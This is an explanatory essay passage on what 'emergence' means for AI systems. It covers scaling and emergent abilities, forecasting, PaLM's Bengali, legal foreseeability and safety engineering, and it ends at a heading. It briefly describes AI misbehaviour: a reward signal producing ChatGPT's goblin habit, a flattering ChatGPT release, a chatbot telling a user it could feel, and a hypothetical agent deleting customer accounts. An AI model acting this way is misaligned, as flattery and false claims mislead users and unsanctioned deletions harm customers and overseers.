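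- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks from which it can put together a wide range of cases.
- Generalisation: abilities that the system acquired on one task help it with different ones.

This list works better as a guide to what to look for than as a definition, because it doesn't specify how many conditions are enough. But it explains why they reject surprise and sudden gains as evidence. How surprising a skill is depends on how much relevant material the training text already contained, as with PaLM's Bengali. A program that fails until somebody adds the last piece will improve suddenly without any change in its level of description. The same could be true of abilities that appear suddenly as models grow.

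Krakauer and colleagues are more impressed by changes inside a network. In unpublished work, Guth and Ménard studied a type of network common in image recognition and found that the statistical pattern of its weights changed in kind at the same point as a peak in its error. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because a new internal structure appeared together with better performance.

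### A board inside a network

Their best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but they could still read the positions of the discs from the network's internal activity.

A board position is a coarse-graining of the game so far. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and the legal moves depend only on the position and whose turn it is, so a player who can see the board doesn't need to remember the earlier moves. If the network tracks the board and uses it to choose moves, it has learned a coarse-graining of this kind on its own.

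Krakauer and colleagues call this a possible example of emergence through compression, but they have two reservations. One is that a later study described the network's internal model as a large "bag of heuristics", a collection of separate rules of thumb. One rule might mark a particular square as black after a particular combination of moves. Enough of these rules could give the right position in nearly every game, but a full description of them would be long, and they might fail in a position unlike those in training.

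This objection concerns how the network works out the board, so the board could still be a good summary of what the network will do. It would pass Carroll and Parola's test if it reliably predicted the network's next moves, even if extracting it took a very long program. Krakauer and colleagues also want the mechanism to be compact. Engineers have reason to want this too, because a compact mechanism is easier to check for positions that nobody has tried.

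The other reservation is that there was only weak evidence that the network used its internal board to predict legal moves. When Li and colleagues altered the internal board, the network's predictions changed to match the altered position. This is some evidence that the board plays a causal role, but it doesn't prove that the network relies on the board in ordinary play.

Evidence from large language models is also mixed. Krakauer and colleagues mention a study in which models trained on language could predict the future behaviour of mathematical systems without further training, which suggests some generalisation. But they also quote 2025 research from Anthropic that found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in relatively simple contexts. A faithful account of the mechanism seemed to need an enormous causal diagram rather than a short description. In September 2025, Krakauer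 and colleagues concluded that the evidence for emergence in language models was provocative but incomplete.

### Predictable and unforeseen

This sense of "emergent" conflicts with the narrow one. Complexity scientists call behaviour emergent when a good summary predicts it, whereas the narrow sense covers behaviour that nobody could reliably predict from the component specifications. A physicist and a safety engineer could therefore agree on all the facts about water flowing through an ordinary pipe but disagree about whether the flow is emergent. The physicist could call it emergent because a few variables predict it, while the engineer could deny this on the grounds that the published data on the water and the pipe are enough to predict it.

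Suppose an agent deletes a file after one odd combination of messages, and nothing similar ever has this effect again. The failure may well be emergent in the narrow sense, but there is no new level of description, because no summary variable predicts it.

A behaviour can also be emergent in both senses, as the Amazon price spiral was for the seller profnath, which presumably knew only its own pricing rule. Someone who recorded the rival's price for a few rounds would have seen it rise by about 27% each time, and could have forecast the next price from the last one. They would not have needed to know about the two programs, their schedules or anything else on the sellers' computers, or even that there were two sellers.

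This law of growth is therefore a good summary, but it was missing from profnath's specification. If profnath had found the law and added it, the next round of increases would no longer have been emergent in the narrow sense, but the law would have been just as good a summary. It would also have been useful, because at 27% a round, a price of $100 takes ten rounds to pass $1,000, which leaves time to stop the program.

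A law found by observation may stop holding without warning. Nothing in the rising prices showed that the spiral was about to end. Engineers can use fluid dynamics more safely because physicists know how its equations follow from the motion of molecules, and therefore when the equations become unreliable, for example in a gas so thin that a small region contains only a few molecules.

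## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

The scaling laws that AI developers use were also found by observation. They relate a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) mention in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that these relationships have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. But a developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the next model will be able to add, translate or write a working program, and some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly.

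Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that extrapolating a scaling law from small models would not have directly predicted it. Scores stay close to the level of random guessing until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above it.

The best-known example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The score was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Yet loss, a measure of a model's average prediction error, falls smoothly as models grow. The paper explains that a single skill is a tiny part of everything a model does, so it can change abruptly while the average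 changes smoothly. Similarly, the weather on one day is harder to forecast than the average for the season.

Experts have also misjudged whether making models larger would help. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

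Wei and colleagues think the scale at which an ability appears can change. They expect that smaller models trained on better data could acquire some of the abilities seen in larger ones.

### From one digit to a whole answer

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that these jumps probably resulted from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If the test gives a mark only when all five digits are right, the model's expected score is p⁵, which rises from 3% to 59% as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

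We can connect this with size through the loss. The loss on a digit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right digit, so p = e^(−loss). In the following invented family of models, the loss halves whenever the number of parameters grows tenfold:

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Chance that a digit is right | Whole answers right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
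| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the smallest model up, but the share of fully correct answers is close to zero for the two smallest models and then rises steeply. When answers are longer, the rise starts at a larger model size. With 20-digit answers, the model with 10 billion parameters would get 0.03% right, and the largest would get 14%.

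A short test makes the jump look sharper. The model with a billion parameters gets 1.8% of its answers right, so on a test of 50 questions it would score zero about 40% of the time. Gaps between model sizes also make the jump look sharper. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use, the largest had 175 billion parameters and the next largest only 6.7 billion. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, think tests of intermediate sizes would probably show a smooth transition.

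Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way, because a model usually gets a mark if it gives the right option the highest probability. With two options, a rise in the right option's probability from 49% to 51% changes the mark from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between that probability and 1, would change only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, which they had multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the sudden gains became gradual. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had claimed appeared under two scoring rules, exact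 match and multiple choice. When they rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, the jumps on the multiple-choice tests disappeared.

Finally, the researchers produced jumps on purpose by changing how they scored small image-recognition networks. These networks get gradually better at reading handwritten digits as they grow, but they seem to gain the ability suddenly if they get a mark only for reading a whole set of digits correctly.

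This last experiment is convincing evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, but it doesn't show that scoring rules created every jump in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. They also admit that the digits of an answer are not really independent. If a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, its share of fully correct answers will be higher than p⁵.

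### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues made some curves look smooth by plotting them on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than a rise from 1% to 10%. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the jumps vanish, but a weaker one of the claim that they are predictable, because a steep curve can be easy to extend if it is straight on a logarithmic scale.

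Better evidence for sudden abilities comes from tests on which the jump remains after a change of metric. According to Berti and colleagues, Wei's team found sharp gains on several tasks even with partial credit, including one about chemical elements and one that involved translating between French and English. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through their training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the models' accuracy, their Brier score and the probability they gave to the right answer all improved markedly only once their loss had fallen below a certain level. The choice of metric therefore can't explain every jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous behaviour in small models, while accepting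 the argument about scoring.

Luck in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Zhao and others trained 200 to 250 small models of each size, changing only the random seed. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The probability of success rose smoothly with size. If this probability is 20% at one size and 60% at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 48% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would look like a sudden new ability. In the language tests, the two groups remained visible under a continuous metric, so the jump from one model to the next was real, but even the best forecast could only have given a probability.

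Sun and Wang looked for jumps in much larger collections of models. They tested 1,186 models on six tasks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This suggests that jumps are less common than the early examples implied. But averaging over so many different models could also hide jumps, because if each family improves suddenly at a different size, the combined curve will rise gradually.

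Jason Wei gave a different reply in 2023. According to Rogers and Luccioni, he argued that all-or-nothing scores are the ones people care about in real tasks. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the jump might then come from the metric rather than from anything particular to language models, since simple image networks show it too.

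These two positions are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the GPT-3 models changed abruptly in how they did arithmetic, but the models still became much more useful for arithmetic between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The same applies to dangerous abilities. If an attack on a computer network needs five steps to succeed, a model that usually gets four of them right is mostly harmless, but a slightly better model may be dangerous.

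### How well developers can forecast

A smooth metric helps a developer only if they can extrapolate it to a larger model and then work out what it implies for the task. Small errors can grow a lot in the second step. A developer who forecasts a per-token accuracy p of 0.95 would expect 77% of five-digit answers to be right, but if p turns out to be 0.90, only 59% will be. For answers 50 tokens long, the same error would turn an expected 8% into 0.5%.

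Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers, as well as on the probability it gives the right one. Schaeffer and others investigated this in a later study, which Berti and colleagues describe. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. Its answer is marked correct if the three wrong answers have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if they have 40%, 20% and 10%, even though the loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

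Developers predict performance better when they choose the test in advance. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Wei contrasted this with problems where performance couldn't be predicted even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni point out that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI knew which evaluation it was aiming at and had worked to make its models scale predictably, whereas nobody had planned the earlier models around BIG-Bench.

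Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see how often scores follow a simple law. On 18 of them, or 39%, scores rose in a straight line after a standard mathematical transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved, went up and down, were very noisy, showed no trend, or shot up in a way that is difficult to extrapolate.

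Lourie and colleagues measured how well one kind of curve fits existing results, so their 61% figure doesn't mean that 61% of abilities are unpredictable. Results that don't fit that kind of curve may fit another, and a curve that fits well may still give a bad forecast for the next model. Sudden improvement was also only one of their five types of irregularity.

More worryingly, Lourie and colleagues found that the pattern can depend on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean law in one project and went up and down in another. The two projects differed in model architecture and the number of answer choices, among other things. On the reading test BoolQ, one project found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues advise developers to check that a law holds in their own setting before relying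 on it, and think better methods may make such laws more dependable.

Some newer methods don't assume that scores follow any particular curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict later test scores from earlier ones. On 66 tests, its forecasts missed the true accuracy by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked for model families that were not in its training records.

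That average is impressive, but averages can hide the cases that matter for safety. A method that was wrong by one point on 65 tests and by 66 points on the last would also have an average error of just under two points. The method also needs earlier scores to extrapolate from, so it helps less with a model that nobody has started to train.

Berti and colleagues describe several methods that try to see an ability coming before ordinary tests can detect it:

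- **Sampling until success.** Hu and others have a model attempt a problem repeatedly until it succeeds. If this takes about 10,000 attempts, its success rate is about 0.01%, which an ordinary test would record as zero. They have tried this only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters.
- **Forecasting in two stages.** Chen and others predict a larger model's loss from the computing power available, then predict its test scores from the loss. Their relative errors were 5% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 10% for one with 13 billion.
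- **Training small models on the task.** Snell and others give small models extra training on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size. From the size of this shift they estimate when larger models will acquire it without extra training, but only up to four times the scale.

Forecasts based on loss can fail when the training data changes. Elhady and others continued training two copies of a version of the language model Llama 2, one on Basque text alone and the other on Basque mixed with 20% English. The two models reached almost the same loss on Basque text, but their accuracy on multiple-choice questions differed. Accuracy jumped by eight points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 in the model trained on the mixture, but never rose sharply in the model trained only on Basque.

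### Four claims behind one word

Researchers who disagree about emergent abilities are often discussing different things. Rogers and Luccioni found at least four uses of the term, two of which contradict each other. Some researchers call a property emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, while others mean that the model learned it from its training data, which would make it simply a learned property. Berti and colleagues add that people often use "emergent" for anything a model can do after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The word also covers the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow task, which need not involve any change in size. For abilities that appear with size, it helps to separate four claims:

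| Claim about an ability | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Smaller models lack it | Giving smaller models better data, better prompts and more attempts |
| Nobody trained the model for it | Searching the training data for relevant material |
| It appears suddenly | Testing more sizes, more metrics and more than one training run per size |
| Nobody could predict it | Comparing the result with serious forecasts made beforehand |

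The second claim can mean that the training data contained nothing relevant, or only that the developers didn't know what it contained. Rogers and Luccioni know of no evidence that any ability is emergent in the first sense. Nobody has a good method for tracing a model's answer to everything in the training text that might have helped, and even a new test question may closely resemble an old one. It is much easier to show that the developers didn't know what was in the data, as with PaLM's Bengali, but this is also less interesting. Rogers and Luccioni remark that training would then be "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

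An ability can appear suddenly and still be predictable. Gu and others, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, mixed made-up biographies into a large collection of web text. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models learned almost none of their facts, even after training on each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, the models began to learn them. The researchers' explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which goes to whatever reduces its loss most. They also found that how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it falls as a fixed power of the model's size, so one can estimate in advance when a larger model will learn it.

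A change can also be surprising without being sudden. For example, a family of models may get slowly worse at a task as the models get larger. Krakauer and colleagues object that no curve of test scores, smooth or sudden, can establish a new level of description.

### From small to large is not from parts to whole

Schaeffer told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that bigger models perform better but that there is no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". But his experiments compared small models with larger ones, and since a small model is not a component of a larger one, they didn't compare a whole with its parts. For example, OpenAI trained the 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models separately, and the larger model does not contain the smaller one.

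As with ChatGPT's goblins, anyone with the finished model could have discovered its skill at addition by running it, in this case on a few hundred sums. The skill could be emergent in the narrow sense only relative to what the developers knew before training, including smaller models' test results. It was emergent at the time if nobody could have reliably forecast it from that knowledge. A failed extrapolation from small models is some evidence that nobody could have, but it is weak evidence if the forecasters gave credit only for fully correct answers and used a test too short to detect a score of 1%.

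The smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found suggest that someone who had measured individual digits in 2020 might have seen the improvement coming. But nobody is known to have made that forecast, and the curves date from three years later, when everyone knew which abilities had appeared. BIG-Bench offers about 40 metrics, so it may not be hard to find one that gives a smooth curve for an ability that has already appeared. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly while the scores stayed near chance, but they said this didn't enable them to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

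Forecasts recorded before each new model is trained would be much better evidence, if they gave a range wide enough to allow for differences between training runs. A series of them would show how often the results fell within the range, and whether the misses included any dangerous abilities. The forecasts would still not cover abilities that nobody had thought to list, and Ganguli and colleagues warn that a model's developers may not know about a whole area of competence until someone happens to enter a prompt that calls for it.

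## Emergence as an explanation and as an excuse

When someone stumbles on an ability that a model's developers had not listed, people often say that it "emerged", as if that explained it. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Futility of Emergence*, objects to this use of the word and compares emergence to the vitalists' life force, which was as satisfying to invoke and explained as little.

### Yudkowsky's argument

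His first premise is that the usual definition of emergence fits nearly everything. If a behaviour is emergent whenever it arises from the interaction of many smaller elements, then everything larger than a single quark is emergent, and calling a market crash emergent gives almost no information about it.

The second premise is that the word yields no new predictions. Someone told that intelligence is emergent learns nothing new about how real minds behave. Yudkowsky's third premise is that people still feel they have learned something and so stop asking questions, even though they have no mechanism in mind whose parts they could examine or change.

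Yudkowsky suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence to see whether anything is lost. "Human intelligence is an emergent product of neurons firing" becomes "Human intelligence is a product of neurons firing." Another test is to replace "emergent" with "magical". He thinks all three versions fit exactly the same observations.

He doesn't object to "emerges from" if a specific model follows it. For example, chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, and quantum electrodynamics describes those interactions in enough detail for people to judge the theory on its merits.

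The Amazon price spiral shows why the exemption matters. Anyone who knows the two sellers' pricing rules can predict the next price and see that holding either seller's price constant will end the spiral. Calling the book's price emergent adds nothing to this explanation, and on its own does not help anyone stop the spiral.

### What the word can rule out

The first premise is exaggerated, although CSET agrees with much of it. CSET says that it is hard to think of a system that doesn't exhibit emergence and that the term therefore "often has limited usefulness". But the weight of a pile of stones does not arise from interactions between them, so it isn't emergent even on the definition that Yudkowsky attacks. It does count as emergent on some looser definitions. If a property is emergent whenever the whole has it and no part does, then ten 200-gram stones have the emergent property of weighing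 more than a kilogram. Stricter definitions exclude far more. For example, the output of the program that adds 7 at every step is not weakly emergent.

Defenders of the word answer the second premise by pointing out that calling something emergent can rule out other explanations. People used to think that the queen directed the work of a beehive. Anyone who calls the hive's organisation emergent denies this and predicts that nobody will find a bee whose orders explain what the others do. Similarly, calling intelligence emergent denies that it comes from one clever neuron or from a special ingredient added to the brain.

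One reply compares "emergent" with "recursive". Quicksort sorts a list recursively, by splitting it and then applying itself to each piece. Someone who knows only that quicksort is recursive could not write the program, but they know more than someone who has heard only that it is magical.

These replies show that the deletion test can give the wrong answer, though how much the word adds depends on the listener. Few people who have heard of neurons think that a single one is intelligent, so most of them would learn nothing from being told that intelligence is emergent. "No bee is in charge" is also clearer than "the hive's organisation is emergent", because everyone will understand it the same way. Yudkowsky later complained that his critics all insisted the word had a useful meaning but each gave a different one.

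Other people use the word to mark a gap in their knowledge. Someone may know exactly how Langton's ant turns on each square and still have no short explanation of why it ends up building a highway. When they call the highway emergent, they mean that the missing explanation is worth looking for. This is the opposite of the complacency Yudkowsky describes, but a listener can't tell from the word alone which attitude the speaker has. *Emergence Spirals* (2025), a reply to Yudkowsky, tries to rescue the term by proposing measures of emergence that are easier to quantify. A good measure would make disagreements easier to settle, but someone would still have to explain why a particular system scored highly.

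### Gaps in explanation

In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, the philosopher John Heil (2025) objects instead that emergence has no undisputed examples against which philosophers can check their theories. Causation has plenty, even though philosophers disagree about its nature, but the competing accounts of emergence seem to describe entirely different phenomena. Heil leaves consciousness aside as a distraction and takes his examples from the origin of life and the appearance of particles after the Big Bang. The magazine's editors introduce his article with a blunter version of the charge, that people who appeal to emergence mistake gaps in explanation for gaps in reality.

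In a passage in Mind Matters' *Is “emergence” — materialism’s bandaid — bad science?*, Heil describes what sceptics believe instead. The parts of a tomato or an animal interact and can change one another dramatically, so the whole has powers that no part has by itself. But these powers are nothing "over and above" the parts, organised and interacting as they are. Sceptics call all such powers "resultant", which stretches the word well beyond sums such as total weight. In *The Last Word on Emergence* (2023), Heil had already criticised Wilson's account and judged the ideas that draw people to emergence to be "largely lacking in merit".

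The editors' charge is fair against anyone who infers a new power from the lack of an explanation. Schmickl did this when he proposed to presume that the density of living cells in the Game of Life is strongly emergent. The charge does not affect the narrow sense of emergence, which concerns only a gap in our predictions. We would still need that sense if we adopted the sceptics' vocabulary and called every failure of an AI system resultant, because an engineer would still have to tell which failures nobody could have predicted.

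"Emergent" in the narrow sense is rather like "undiagnosed" in medicine. It may be true and important that an illness is undiagnosed, and it is a good reason to order more tests, but no doctor would give it as the cause of the symptoms. Similarly, someone who calls ChatGPT's goblin habit emergent may be making a true and checkable claim about what the developers could have forecast, but that claim doesn't explain the habit. ChatGPT developed it because a reward signal gave higher scores to answers with goblins in them.

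So "emergence" can be part of a good explanation of why a company didn't warn people about a system's behavior, if the company can show what it tried to forecast and what information it used. It is never a good explanation of why the system behaved that way.

### How PaLM came to know Bengali

The *60 Minutes* segment in April 2023 used the word to answer the first question. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, the programme told viewers that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that one system could translate "all of Bengali" after very little prompting in the language. Quartz repeated the story that the system had taught itself Bengali.

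Margaret Mitchell's correction was that Bengali made up 0.026% of PaLM's training data, which is a small share but a lot of text. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) puts the training data at 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million of them were Bengali. Even if an average Bengali word took up five tokens, PaLM would have trained on 40 million words of Bengali, the equivalent of 400 novels of 100,000 words each. In a tweet that BuzzFeed News quoted, Mitchell explained that a prompt in Bengali easily leads a model trained on Bengali to what it has already learned of the language.

 

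Translation needs a further explanation, since a person could read 400 novels in a language without learning to translate it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said in 2022 that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning the same sentence in both languages. The month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, published a search of PaLM's training data. They used software to find passages that mixed English with another language, then looked within each passage for pairs of sentences with nearly the same meaning. They found over 30 million pairs across 44 languages, with at least thousands in each language, including Bengali. Such software makes mistakes, especially with rarer languages, but thousands of Bengali pairs are hard to reconcile with Pichai's claim that PaLM had seen none.

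To find out whether the pairs mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained them. These passages made up only 0.5% of the training examples. The researchers scored translations into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one:

| Model size | With translated passages | Without them |
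|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 24.0 | 22.2 |

The larger model depended on the pairs much less, so the pairs may account for only part of the skill of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The small models could barely translate the group of scarcer languages that includes Bengali, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the skill shown on television.

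The researchers also found that languages with more ordinary text in the data had more translations too (the correlation was 0.94). Someone who knew how much Bengali was in the data could therefore have estimated how many Bengali translations it contained. This explanation is incomplete, but it identifies something engineers can count, remove and test.

### Emergence as awakening

In the same broadcast, Google's chatbot Bard was asked why it helps people and answered, "Because it makes me happy." Manyika explained that such systems learn from books and other writing by people with feelings, so it is no surprise that they sometimes sound as if somebody were there. He added, "There's nobody there." His explanation accounts well for Bard's words, but it doesn't show that Bard has no experiences.

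Some users take the opposite view and describe a chatbot's "emergence" as an awakening, often one that happens over many conversations. *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), published in Rolling Stone, describes a mechanic in Idaho who began using ChatGPT for help at work. According to his wife, it later told him that his questions had ignited a spark of life and that it could now feel.

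Such people may be right that a chatbot's manner changes over a long exchange, and the resulting character may be one that nobody designed. It could be emergent in the narrow sense. But much of what these users see has an ordinary explanation. The earlier conversation is part of the model's input, so someone who keeps asking whether the chatbot is waking up supplies the beginning of a familiar kind of story, and the model continues it. Training that rewards pleasing answers, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, also makes the model less likely to contradict the user.

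A user can check part of this explanation by starting a new conversation with memory switched off and suggesting instead that the chatbot is a tool and has never felt anything. If it agrees just as readily, its earlier agreement was poor evidence of an awakening. This would not prove that the chatbot has no experiences, because the test only shows how its answers depend on what people say to it.

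### Keeping people in view

Pelley asked Pichai why Google had released a system that it did not fully understand. Pichai replied that we don't fully understand the human mind either. That is true, but it hardly answers the question, since nobody chose to build and release the human mind. Pichai also said that Google was holding back more advanced versions of Bard for further testing. Emily Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to write appropriate regulation, and she warned against letting companies shift accountability onto AI systems.

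In *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, the legal scholar Daria Kim (2024) tries to block that move by explaining that a neural network's emergent property is its capacity to predict numbers from new data. A single artificial neuron lacks this capacity, just as a single brick provides no shelter. But each layer of the network calculates its output from the previous layer's output, so the numbers and the rules for combining them completely determine the prediction.

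Kim therefore calls the capacity weakly emergent. She uses the term more broadly than Bedau, for anything that arises from how the parts are organised, without any new higher-level power. She says that calling a network a "black box" should mean that we have little insight into how its numbers relate to meanings, not that a hidden agent is at work. She thinks attributing personality to such a system is as bizarre as attributing it to a growing crystal. In her view, lawyers should concentrate instead on the "increasingly dispersed and distanced human causation" behind AI systems.

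This is a good reply to anyone who says that a system acted of its own accord and that the company is therefore blameless. But we can't work out whom to blame from determinism alone. The weather may be deterministic too, and nobody is liable for a storm. AI systems are different because people choose their training data, reward signals, tools and release date. In the goblin case, different people may have made each of these choices, which is what Kim means by dispersed causation. Her comparison with crystals also needs some care, because supposing that a chess program wants to win can help us predict its moves, and we can do this without holding the program responsible for anything.

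Ryan Calo had earlier made emergence a legal category in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), which names it as one of three distinctive qualities of robots, along with having a physical body and seeming to people like social beings. He uses the word for useful behaviour that nobody can fully predict, and prefers it to "autonomy", which suggests more independence than robots have. He worries that courts will struggle when a robot causes harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and that the victim may have nobody to hold liable.

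In his reply, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin agrees that emergent behaviour makes responsibility harder to assign, particularly when many people have contributed to a system's software. But he denies that technologies have essential qualities that determine the right legal rules, since much depends on how people use a technology. He sees the problem as how to distribute rights and responsibilities among people. This seems the better starting point, because a court that finds a behaviour was emergent must still decide which people should have acted differently.

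### Foreseeing the kind of harm

In negligence law, that decision depends partly on foreseeability. Courts in Britain and many other countries generally ask whether a careful person could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, even if not exactly how it would happen.

The Scottish case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) is a standard example. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have been expected to foresee the explosion.

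The principle has limits. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos-cement cover fell into a vat of very hot liquid. A minute or two later, a chemical change that nobody then knew about made the liquid erupt and burn a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and found the employer not liable. Liability therefore depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm.

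Suppose a company gives an AI agent permission to delete files, and an odd combination of messages leads it to delete a customer's accounts. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the effect of those messages, which would make the particular act emergent in the narrow sense. But it is easy to foresee that an agent with permission to delete files might delete the wrong ones. Even without knowing which messages would cause the trouble, the company could have required a person to confirm each deletion.

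Test results can also make a failure foreseeable in this way. A model that has passed thousands of random tests may still fail on a small share of prompts, so the operator of a busy service should expect some failures every day, even without knowing which prompts will cause them. Whether the operator is negligent also depends on how serious the failures are and what it would cost to prevent them.

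The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach. Under Article 9, providers of high-risk systems will have to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system as intended. They will also have to evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include misuse that may result from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. A provider therefore can't disregard every failure that involves somebody else's software. Because of the word "reasonably", providers may be excused for missing risks that nobody could have found with a sensible amount of effort. But they must also evaluate risks that come to light in data gathered after a system goes on sale, so a behaviour that was unforeseeable at release may be foreseeable once customers have reported it.

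## Why safe parts do not make a safe system

The EU's AI Act requires a company to evaluate how its AI system might interact with other software. The company can do this only if its engineers can find the dangerous interactions before a customer does. Safety engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, when flaws in how the parts of new military aircraft and missiles fitted together repeatedly went unnoticed until they caused accidents. Many of these engineers call safety an emergent property.

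### A property that only the whole has

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) contains the best-known statement of this view. An engineer can measure how reliably a valve opens on a bench, but cannot tell whether it is safe without knowing which plant it will go into. Similarly, a gun may be safe to fire in an empty desert but unsafe in a crowded shopping mall, even though it is equally reliable in both places.

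Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which she defines as unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have either without the other. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while it leaks poison into the neighbourhood. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it bursts.

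On this view, engineers make a system safe by imposing constraints on how its parts behave and interact. For example, the doors of an automated train must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. They must also open anywhere in an emergency, so the designers have to reconcile two conflicting constraints. In Leveson's accident model, STAMP, an accident happens when such a constraint is not adequately enforced.

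Safety can be emergent in Leveson's sense and still be predictable. Household bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner are each reasonably safe alone, but together they give off chlorine gas. The danger comes from the combination, so it fits her definition, but it is not emergent in the narrow sense because anyone who reads the warning on the bottle can predict it.

Leveson calls emergent properties "irreducible", which sounds like the strong claim, but in the same paper she says that the shape of an apple is "eventually explainable" in terms of its cells. The two remarks are consistent if she means that a description of single cells has no use for the word "shape", which is close to the idea of a new level of description. Her later paper *Safety-III* says that emergent properties arise from the interactions and relationships among the parts, and that one has to study the whole to understand them.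 Her whole programme assumes that engineers can understand them this way.

The safety of each part still matters. Stoop (2016), in *Safety; a system state or property?*, argues that people who treat safety as emergent should also consider hazards intrinsic to a technology. A language model that readily explains how to make a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any product.

### The Mars Polar Lander

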